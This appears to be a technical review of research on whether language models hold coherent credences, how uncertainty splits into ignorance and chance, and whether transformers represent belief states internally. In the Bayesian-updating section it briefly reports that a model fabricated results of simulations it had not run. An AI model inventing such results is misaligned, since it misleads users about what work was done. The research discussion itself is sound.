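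### Do the figures obey the rules of probability?

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) also tested whether these figures meet Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement. Zhu and Griffiths combined a model's judgements about related events into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). The sums deviated from zero systematically, in ways that resembled human errors. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do.

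*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses bets to test whether a model's probabilities are coherent. Suppose a model gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5. A bettor with those probabilities should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket on the first outcome and 0.50 for a ticket on the second, where the winning ticket pays 1. Buying both would cost 1.10 and return exactly 1, whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the probabilities break a basic rule of probability.

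The study tested three models on 30 groups of related forecasting questions, where the probabilities in each group have to follow certain rules. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a review score of at least 95% than one of at least 90%. When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, most of them broke most of the rules in over half of the cases. When they answered related questions in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 failed in only one of the 30 groups.

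Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent shared representation to draw on in separate conversations. Separate conversations are the better test for internal credences, because a model that gave a claim 80% earlier in the same conversation can get 20% for its denial by subtraction, without any settled credence about the event.

The method of measurement also affects how coherent a model seems. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. For one Qwen model, the deviation was 0.293 when the researchers used the probability of the first token and 0.122 when they asked the model to state a figure. Probabilities taken closer to the network's raw output are therefore not always more coherent. Probes do not clearly solve the problem either. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in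 Large Language Models* (2026), probabilities read from activations met four coherence conditions at once in at most 0.206% of cases, although even a minute violation of one condition counted as a failure.

Incoherence alone doesn't show that a model has no credences, because people have them and are incoherent too. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) similarly points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution. But large inconsistencies make it hard to say which figure is the model's credence. If a model gives 70% to a claim and 60% to the claim's denial, its credence in the claim might be 70%, 40% or something in between.

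Coherence also requires beliefs to change correctly when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule says how:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

The credence in a hypothesis after seeing evidence depends on the earlier credence and on how strongly the hypothesis predicted the evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o passages of varying relevance and measured confidence with all three methods. Helpful passages raised it, as they should. Irrelevant passages should have left it unchanged, but they lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on science questions from 0.85 to 0.71. Adding sentences that contradicted half of a helpful passage left the model's confidence as high as with the original passage alone.

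One weakness of the test is that the answer can change along with the evidence. In one example, a question about cells comes with a passage about car tyres, and the model answers "tire" with a confidence of 0.1. This low confidence in "tire" doesn't show whether the model's credence in its original answer, "mitochondria", has changed.

Filbry and colleagues avoided this by asking for a full probability distribution over a fixed set of hypotheses. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments, and the prompt gave all the relevant probabilities. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' updates were far from what Bayes' rule requires, but with it the best models were almost exactly right. In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of simulations it had not run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation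 and came close to the correct answer.

These results are encouraging for the use of models in scientific inference. They are weaker evidence that models have internal credences, because the successful models wrote out Bayes' rule and did the calculation in text. A student can do the same calculation for a made-up protein without believing anything about it.

Researchers disagree about what such tests measure. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes token probabilities as direct access to a model's internal beliefs. *BASIL* (2025), which studies how models update when a user pushes an opinion, uses "beliefs" only for the estimates that models give and does not assume that these estimates match any internal state. BASIL's usage is safer, since none of these experiments examined an internal state separately from the output.

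### When the measures disagree

If a model has a single degree of confidence in each answer, different methods of measuring it should rank the answers similarly. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested this in five small Qwen2.5 models, using factual questions and mathematics problems. The correlation between stated confidence and the other signals (agreement among samples, and probes on the activations) was only 0.086, where 1 means identical rankings. Samples and probes agreed moderately, but some agreement was expected because the researchers had trained the probes to predict whether the samples would disagree.

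Even different ways of asking the models how confident they were gave different results. The researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass. Correlations between these three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. For the decision, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. Yet the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

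Pawitan and Holmes found a similar conflict when they asked for betting odds. GPT-4 Turbo had given a confidence of at least 95% for 78% of its answers to questions about causes, but it never offered better than even odds on them. The conflict may come from a misreading of the request, since bookmakers quote shorter odds for likelier outcomes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' stated confidence depended less on the wording of the request.

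One possible explanation is that there are several states. Asking a model for its confidence might draw on a separate evaluation of the answer, while sampling reflects the process that chose it. If so, each measure should be fairly stable and contain information that the others lack. This fits the machine translation results in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), where stated confidence and token probabilities performed about equally well but had little or no correlation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also cites evidence that the signals for stated confidence and for calibration lie in separate directions in the residual stream. It is harder to explain this way why stated confidence was unstable in Ghosh and colleagues' small models.

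Another possibility is that there is one state and the methods measure it badly. About 87% of the numerical replies in Ghosh and colleagues' study were 90 or higher, and scores that vary so little are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. A model might also have a usable estimate but express it poorly. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) found in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* that models' use of expressions of certainty and doubt was limited and not robust. If poor measurement is the problem, the methods should agree more with better questions and more capable models. The greater stability of larger models is weak evidence for this explanation.

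Finally, there may be no such state. A stated figure might reflect only what people usually write after a question of that kind, while the spread of samples reflects how many continuations fit the text. The output reading would still be correct, and the spread would still help predict errors. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all the measures, agreement among samples had twice the resolution of stated confidence. But disagreement between the measures can't prove that an internal state is absent, because bad measurements of a real state would disagree too. The evidence for a single state would be stronger if one change to the activations moved the stated figure, the spread of samples and the probability of "True" together.

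## Telling ignorance from chance

Suppose a language model is asked whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and then whether the 5,641st digit of pi is odd or even. It has never learned that digit and can't calculate it, so it should give each answer a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Both output distributions then have an entropy of 1 bit, even though the digit can be looked up and the result of the coin toss can't. If "the model is uncertain" describes only the output distribution, it leaves open whether the model lacks a fact that would settle the question.

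Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from chance and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a weather forecaster. She may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate could easily be wrong.

The boundary between ignorance and chance depends on what one treats as knowable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, which would make even the coin's uncertainty epistemic. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, add that the boundary depends on what counts as an answer, since different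 strings of tokens can have the same meaning. Once both are fixed, the distinction is definite. However long it trains, a model that reads only the words "a fair coin" can't do better than 0.5 at predicting the toss, but training can improve its answers about pi.

### Measuring disagreement between models

The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses a set of models instead of one. Total uncertainty is the entropy of their average prediction, and it splits into two parts:

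H(Y) = H(Y | Θ) + I(Y; Θ)

Here Y is the answer and Θ is a model picked from the set. H(Y | Θ) is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and it counts as aleatoric because it would remain even if one knew which model to use. The mutual information I(Y; Θ) is the rest of the total entropy. It grows as the models disagree more, and it counts as epistemic. For two models that predict a coin toss, the parts are as follows, in bits.

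| Probability of heads from each model | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each prediction in the middle row has an entropy of −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72. The average prediction is 0.5 in every row, so the average alone doesn't distinguish the rows.

Such a set can consist of networks sampled from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. It can also be an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) notes that ensembles usually have only five to ten members, because each one takes a lot of computation. Language models are too large for either approach in its full form. *Uncertainty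 Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists substitutes researchers use, such as ensembles of small add-ons to a single model or several clarified versions of the same question. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), nobody has a practical way to estimate the mutual information itself at this scale.

The formula also measures disagreement between models, which is awkward for anyone looking for a state inside one network. As *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, a predictor that gives a single distribution has an epistemic uncertainty of 0 by definition. In the bottom row of the table, one model is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails, so the full bit of epistemic uncertainty comes from their disagreement, and neither model is in an uncertain state. A Bayesian neural network is a partial exception because it includes a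 distribution over its weights, but that distribution becomes uncertainty about a particular question only when someone draws several networks from it and compares their answers. A chatbot has one set of weights, so calling it epistemically uncertain in this sense means that similar models with different training would disagree.

### What the disagreement means

The formula gives odd results even as a description of a set. Wimmer and colleagues consider a learner who has never seen a particular coin tossed and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is a common way to represent complete ignorance, yet the formula attributes 0.72 bits to chance and only 0.28 to ignorance. For a learner who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, it attributes the maximum of 1 bit to ignorance, even though this learner knows much more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information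 measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

One can defend the formula as a measure of how much of the uncertainty about the next toss would disappear if the learner found out the bias. If any bias is possible, most of that uncertainty would usually remain, so 0.28 is correct in that sense, but it doesn't measure how little the learner knows about the coin.

Their experiments reveal a problem that this defence doesn't solve. They trained image classifiers on growing shares of the available data, using ten-member ensembles and an approximate Bayesian method. The noise in the images and labels does not depend on how many examples a network has seen, so the aleatoric part, the estimate of chance, should not shrink with more data. In three out of four cases it started high and then fell, so it evidently included some ignorance.

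Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many quantities. "Epistemic uncertainty" can mean the spread of the possible weights, how much one more observation would reveal about them, or how much predictions would sharpen with unlimited data. Researchers often treat the mutual information as the last of these, but it is only an estimate of it. The estimate was far off even in models simple enough for the team to calculate everything exactly, because a model trained on little data is bad at simulating the data it would get next.

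They would start instead from a decision and how bad each possible mistake would be. Uncertainty is then the expected loss from the best available action, and its reducible part is how much this loss would fall under a specified way of learning and collecting data. This is clearer, but it makes reducibility a fact about what would happen in future training. A network's current activations could contain an estimate of that, just as a student can sense which subjects more study would help with, but the activations don't determine how much the loss would fall.

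Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual measure of it, mutual information. His example is in effect a machine with two buttons. The left button lights a red or a green lamp at random. A hidden switch, set by a coin toss, determines which lamp the right button lights. The training data contain only presses of the left button, so more of them would reveal nothing about the switch. Measured by mutual information, uncertainty about the right button is entirely epistemic, because knowing the switch would remove all of it. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more training data removes, and by that definition none of it is epistemic, even though a single press of the right button would reveal which lamp it lights.

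Young then trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisier version, in which the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout. The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because good training had led all the networks to the same reasonable prediction, although none could determine how the switch was set. Low disagreement can therefore be a sign of successful training even when the networks lack the information to answer the question. In linear models with more weights than data points, Young found that the size of the disagreement depends on how widely engineers scatter the random starting weights, a setting that, like the temperature, carries no information about the model's knowledge.

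### Two answers to the same question

A different approach changes the training data. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, imagine a model that predicts from X-rays whether a broken bone needs a cast, and gives each scan in a large group a 50% probability. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't distinguish them. If each scan comes with one doctor's verdict, half the verdicts are yes in both cases, so the data look the same. Verdicts from two independent doctors would distinguish the cases, because the doctors would disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

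Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. Their model learns to predict two independent answers to the same question, and it may look at one before predicting the other. A model that already knows the true probabilities gains nothing by peeking. The amount that it gains therefore measures its ignorance. For an answer y,

V = p(y) · [p(y | y) − p(y)]

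where p(y) is the probability without a peek and p(y | y) is the probability after the model has seen y as the other answer. For a fair coin, seeing heads changes nothing, so V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, one look settles it, and V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. This is exactly the squared error of the original prediction, since the true probability of heads is 0 or 1 and the model had said 0.5. Johnson and colleagues proved that V equals the squared error on average whenever the model is calibrated at predicting pairs, a property they call second-order calibration.

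The researchers tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The networks had to predict what share of people chose each label. In a harder version, the researchers added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
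| Best pair-trained network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate of its error stayed the same while its actual error nearly tripled, as one might fear from Young's argument. Training on the pairs seems to have produced the better estimates, because a network of the same design trained without them also badly underestimated its error.

The method carries over to text, with some difficulty. Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 19 million parameters on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each with two randomly chosen true replies. They divided the probability of a reply by its probability once the model had seen that same reply. Suppose there are ten equally likely ways to name a digit. If the model knows the digit, each wording has a probability of 0.1 both before and after the model sees the reply, so the ratio is 1. If the model considers all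 ten digits equally likely, each wording starts at 0.01 and rises to 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1. The ratio therefore measures the model's ignorance of the digit, unaffected by the variety of wordings. Keeping replies with a ratio near 1 left as few false statements as keeping the most probable replies or grouping replies by meaning, and often fewer. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it passed 10,000.

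Higher-order calibration extends the idea from pairs to any number of answers. The model predicts a mixture of probabilities, such as "half of these scans are at 0% and half at 100%", and it is calibrated if the cases that receive this prediction are mixed in that way. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues proved that a calibrated model's estimate of chance equals the true amount of chance, averaged over the cases it can't tell apart. The requirement for repeated answers is hard to avoid. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proved that a pair predictor with only one real answer per question can estimate total uncertainty but can't divide it into ignorance and chance. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines a form of calibration that can be checked with single answers, but it tests only whether the average of each predicted mixture is right, so the spread could still be wrong.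 Repeated answers are also unavailable for many events, such as how a patient fares after an operation, because they happen only once.

On this theory, a single network is ignorant in the sense that it treats different cases as if they were the same. But this is a relation between the network and the world, and the network need not represent it. A model that groups clear X-rays with ambiguous ones may have nothing in its activations to indicate that it does so. Training on pairs pushes a network to develop such an indicator, but most language models haven't been trained this way.

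### Looking inside one language model

In practice, measures based on a language model's output confuse different sources of uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that they work best when missing knowledge is the only source. If a question has many good answers, the uncertainty scores rise even though nothing is wrong. If a question is ambiguous, the scores tend to be too low, because the model picks one interpretation and answers it with apparent confidence. Ambiguity may leave its own trace in the activations. For each of four kinds of ambiguity, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) looks for directions that separate ambiguous sentences from clear rewrites.

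Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues searched most directly for the distinction between ignorance and chance, in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). They contrast "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one correct continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. Nobody knows the true distribution of ordinary text, so they used a larger model as a stand-in. They took tokens on which a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was uncertain (entropy between 2 and 3 bits). If a 30- or 65-billion-parameter model was almost certain of the token, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model was about as uncertain as the small one, they labelled it aleatoric.

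Linear probes on the small model's activations predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.94 for the 30-billion model and 0.93 for the 65-billion one. The small model's entropy alone reached only 0.54, partly because the researchers chose tokens with similar entropy. They also balanced the two groups by the preceding token so the probes couldn't rely on it. Probes trained only on Wikipedia still scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and a question-and-answer forum. These figures exclude borderline tokens. When those were included, accuracy fell from the mid-80s to about 75%.

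The result shows that one network's activations contain information about which kind of uncertainty it has, but it is less clear that they contain a signal of ignorance. Many of the tokens that only the large model could predict were dates, names and technical terms. A probe could succeed by detecting that a date comes next, because uncertainty about a date usually comes from lacking a fact. The comparison with entropy doesn't rule this out, because the full list of logits would also reveal that the likely tokens are all years. The labels can also be wrong, because if neither model has learned a fact, the method counts the small model's ignorance as chance.

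A second test by Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues needs no larger model. They gave the small model a prompt followed by one of its own candidate continuations, marked the start of a new document, and repeated the prompt. A model that lacks a fact should copy the suggestion, while one that faces an open choice should not. A transformer learned to do this in a toy task, though the first digit of each question told it whether the answer was fixed or random. The test separated the two kinds of token with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 in the LLaMA models, but was close to chance in the Pythia models, at about 0.54. In these tests, ordinary language models therefore show at most a weak tendency to act on the distinction, and it depends on the model.

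A coin of unknown bias allows a cleaner test, because we can calculate how much a new toss should change the prediction. Suppose one prompt lists 1 head and 1 tail, and another lists 50 of each. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the next toss has a 0.5 chance of heads in both cases. One more head should raise that chance to 0.6 after the short record, but only to about 0.505 after the long one. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses such coins to examine whether Llama, Qwen and Gemma models separate what they predict from the weight of the evidence behind it. A model that updates correctly must treat the two records differently, even though it first makes the same prediction from both. It might keep a running summary of how likely each bias is, which would be a simple belief state. But a transformer can also make the same predictions by recounting the tosses each time.

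## Theorems about internal models and belief states

If a task could be done only with an internal model, a network's success at it would prove that the network has one, without anyone looking inside. Several theorems are meant to establish such a link between success and internal models.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970). Their regulator responds to events in a system, as a control tower responds to aircraft. The event and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of how much the outcome varies. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that does this always responds to the same event in the same way.

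To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways, with different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other could make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between responses with the same outcome, and this randomness can be removed without changing the outcome. The resulting regulator is a function from events to responses, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind a model of the system.

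That is a very weak sense of "model". For example, a device meant to steady a lamp that flickers with the mains voltage could always switch the lamp off. The outcome would then be perfectly constant, so the device would be an optimal regulator. Its response would be a constant function of the voltage, which would make it a model of the mains by the theorem's standard. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object to the theorem in *General agents contain world models* because the regulator may take the same action in every state.

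The premises also rarely hold. The regulator must be exactly optimal and as simple as possible. Conant and Ashby conceded that other regulators might do equally well without being models, but dismissed them as "unnecessarily complex". A network with billions of parameters could easily be one of these. The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond directly to the system's true state, but most real regulators have to infer that state from partial evidence.

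Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem describes how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates something successfully, so it fits the view that a model is an observer's interpretation better than the view that it is an internal state of the agent.

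### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues proved a much stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They use "world model" in the narrow reinforcement-learning sense of an estimate of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, that the transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other.

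The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

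If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Longer goals can make up for a poor success rate. If n were 10,001, an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate would still reveal P to within about 0.02.

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice. Suppose a door sticks, and we don't know how often it opens when a robot pushes it. We let the robot pursue either of two goals. Both involve pushing the door ten times, but one requires the door to open at most r times and the other requires it to open more than r times. The robot must first press a blue button for one goal or a red button for the other, so its first action shows which goal it considers more likely to succeed.

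If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, but the chance of more than seven is only 38%. A perfect agent therefore switches goals when we raise r from 6 to 7. We can infer from this switch alone that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact.

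The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes without revealing anything about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to environments that are only partly visible and to agents that act partly at random, though the choices of these partly random agents give less accurate estimates.

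This does not show that the agent stores a world model. Richens and colleagues say that the model is encoded in the agent's policy, the complete rule that links situations and goals to actions, and that the theorem doesn't show the agent using it to plan. The method extracts the probability by testing the policy on many goals. For each goal, the robot only has to determine which of two outcomes is more likely, so its activations at that moment need not contain the figure of 70%. A stored table with the right button for each value of r would produce the same choices, so we could extract the same probability from it.

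Richens and colleagues infer that the activations of any sufficiently general agent must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. But this conclusion holds only for the activations across all the goals taken together. Li and colleagues' definition requires a simple function that reads the model from the activations at one layer on a single occasion, and the theorem does not provide one.

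The proof uses only n goals, few enough to memorise. Cifuentes notes that the total number of goals grows doubly exponentially with n, so a network that succeeds at all of them can't rely on a table and has to compute its answers. Storing each transition probability once would be an efficient way to do that. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't include this argument about efficiency.

### When training recovers hidden variables

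Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, make economy a premise. They also assume that hidden variables generate the data, and they ask when a network's representation will match those variables. This is hard to answer because the data alone don't determine what the variables are. For example, if the positions of two hidden switches determine what a camera records, we could describe the situation by the two positions, or by the position of the first switch and whether the second matches it. Either description can be computed from the other, so both fit the pictures equally well.

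Zhang and colleagues choose between the two descriptions by preferring simple functions. If each position is written as +1 or −1, any function of the switches is a weighted sum of products of their positions. The degree of the function is the number of variables in its largest product. Whether the switches match is the product of the two positions, so it has degree 2. In the second description, whether they match is a single variable, with degree 1, but the position of the second switch becomes a product of two variables, with degree 2.

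| Question | Degree using both positions | Degree using first position and match |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the first switch? | 1 | 1 |
| Where is the second switch? | 1 | 2 |
| Do they match? | 2 | 1 |

If all three questions are equally common, neither description is simpler overall. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that, averaged over all possible tasks, every representation that preserves the necessary information is equally complex. But if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are even slightly more common, a learner that finds the simplest solution to enough tasks will recover those variables, apart from their order and signs. A single task isn't enough, because solving it directly is never more complex than building a general representation first.

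The theorem assumes an idealised learner that finds the exact minimum of complexity over an unlimited number of tasks, a few of which must require it to output a hidden variable directly. Next-token prediction resembles a large number of tasks, so the theorem gives some reason to expect world models in language models. It doesn't show that a particular network has one, and the design of the network also matters. Standard networks failed to extend polynomial curves beyond the range of their training data, but did much better when Zhang and colleagues replaced half the activation functions in each layer with ones that left a number unchanged or squared it.

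The theorem also assumes that the data fully determine the hidden variables. When they don't, a predictor can at best assign probabilities to the variables' possible values.

### Two random bits and their exclusive-or

Consider a source that repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. In each group of three, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But if the second bit is 1, the third will be 1 if the first was 0, and 0 if the first was 1. An ideal predictor that has located the start of a group must therefore distinguish between the two possible first bits, even though it makes the same prediction for the second bit in both cases.

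The problem is harder if the predictor isn't given the positions where the groups begin. The source is in one of five hidden states, and the predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to them.

| Hidden state | Before any bit | After seeing 0 | After seeing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new group is about to begin | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The first bit was 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The first bit was 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
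| The third bit is due and will be 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The third bit is due and will be 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| *Chance that the next bit is 1* | *1/2* | *1/2* | *1/2* |

These figures follow from Bayes' rule. For example, a bit is the first in its group with probability 1/3, and a first bit is 1 with probability 1/2, so the probability of both is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The overall probability of a 1 is 1/2, so after a 1 is seen, the probability that it was the first bit of a group is 1/6 ÷ 1/2 = 1/3.

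*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally as any summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full past does. The next-token distribution alone does not meet this definition, because it is the same in all three columns.

The next-bit probability also doesn't show how uncertain the predictor is about the source's state. The entropy of the belief state is 2.25 bits at the start and 1.92 bits after one observation. Eventually the sequence rules out the wrong ways of dividing it into threes, and the predictor can then be certain that a new group is about to begin. The entropy of its belief state is then 0, but it still assigns probability 1/2 to each value of the next bit, as it did when it didn't know the source's state, because the first bit of a group is random.

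### Belief states in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers trained to predict sources of this kind. They calculated the correct belief state for every possible input, recorded the network's activations, and then fitted a linear function from the activations to the belief states.

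Their first source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states can be drawn as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Together, the points form a fractal. The linear function recovered this fractal from the activations. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone could not have produced the fractal. A function fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and the fractal became clearer as training progressed.

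This result is less informative than it looks. In Mess3, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief state, so the representation is not emergent in Li and colleagues' sense.

The exclusive-or source is a better test, since many of its 36 possible belief states share a next-token distribution. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. They closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token distributions much less well (R² = 0.31). The comparison somewhat favours belief states, because the researchers had fitted the linear function to them. Even so, the activations clearly separated contexts that had the same next-token distribution.

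The researchers could recover these belief states only by combining the activations of all the layers. This makes sense for a transformer, because the last layer's output at each position is used only to predict the next token, while computation at later positions draws on the earlier layers.

The exclusive-or network is therefore a clear example of uncertainty as an internal state, because the correct uncertainty is known exactly and can be read from the activations but not from the output distribution. This result is not mathematically guaranteed. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the same source perfectly but does not represent its belief states linearly.

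### How transformers compute beliefs

Bayes' rule updates a belief one observation at a time, whereas a transformer processes all earlier tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out how one-layer transformers handle this difference on variants of Mess3.

The attention block adds up one contribution from each token. Each contribution points towards the hidden state that the token is evidence for, and it shrinks with distance because the source may have changed state since. If the source moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the contribution is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step. With x = 0.15, a token's influence falls to 55% after one step and about 30% after two. Adding the contributions treats each token as separate evidence, which only approximates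 Bayes' rule. The feed-forward block then adjusts the result to nearly the right shape.

The theory also predicted that networks with a single attention head would fail when x is greater than 1/3. Above that value, the source changes state so often that evidence for a state now counts against it one step later, which makes the multiplier negative. A single attention head, the unit that weights the earlier tokens, can't assign negative weights. Networks with one head did represent the belief states incompletely and predicted worse, while networks with two heads learned the predicted solution. These results are stronger evidence for a mechanism than a good linear fit, although they come from very small networks and one family of sources.

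The match with Bayes' rule may never become exact. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The prediction error and the error in the recovered belief states both fell steadily. But in one run ten times longer still, the error in the belief states began to rise and then levelled off. The network may have been settling on a representation close but not identical to the ideal belief states.

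### Does the network use them?

A linear function can also fit belief states well when the network hasn't learned them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), a linear function recovered belief states from transformers trained on sources with four hidden states, with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. It did about as well with an untrained transformer, and at least as well with a plain record of the last four tokens. Random weights can pass on information about recent tokens, and a belief state may depend on little else. This can't fully explain Shai and colleagues' results, because their fit improved during training for both sources.

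In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network uses its belief states. They changed the activations to represent a different belief state and checked whether the output changed as Bayes' rule predicts. They compared ordinary regression, which Shai and colleagues had used, with a version that penalises large weights.

| Method | Error in reading belief states | Error in output after the change |
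|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Penalised regression | 0.0040 | 0.002 |

Ordinary regression recovered the belief states from the activations almost perfectly, but changing the activations along the directions it found had virtually no effect on the output. It had put over 90% of its weight on a direction in which the activations hardly vary and which the network does not use. Penalised regression recovered the belief states less accurately, but changing the activations along its directions shifted the output largely as predicted. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by its effect on the output, so their result shows that usable directions exist but does not show that regression will reliably find them.

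The experiment can't distinguish a belief state from the next-token distribution because it used Mess3. A similar experiment on the exclusive-or network could distinguish them. Researchers would change the network's representation of the first bit from 0 to 1 in an early layer. The prediction for the second bit should stay at 50–50, and the prediction for the third should flip.

### From artificial sources to language

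None of this shows that large language models have belief states of the same kind. Shai and colleagues' sources had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, nobody can calculate the correct belief states to compare with the activations. A full list of probabilities would also be longer than the residual stream vector, so a model would have to compress any belief state it stored.

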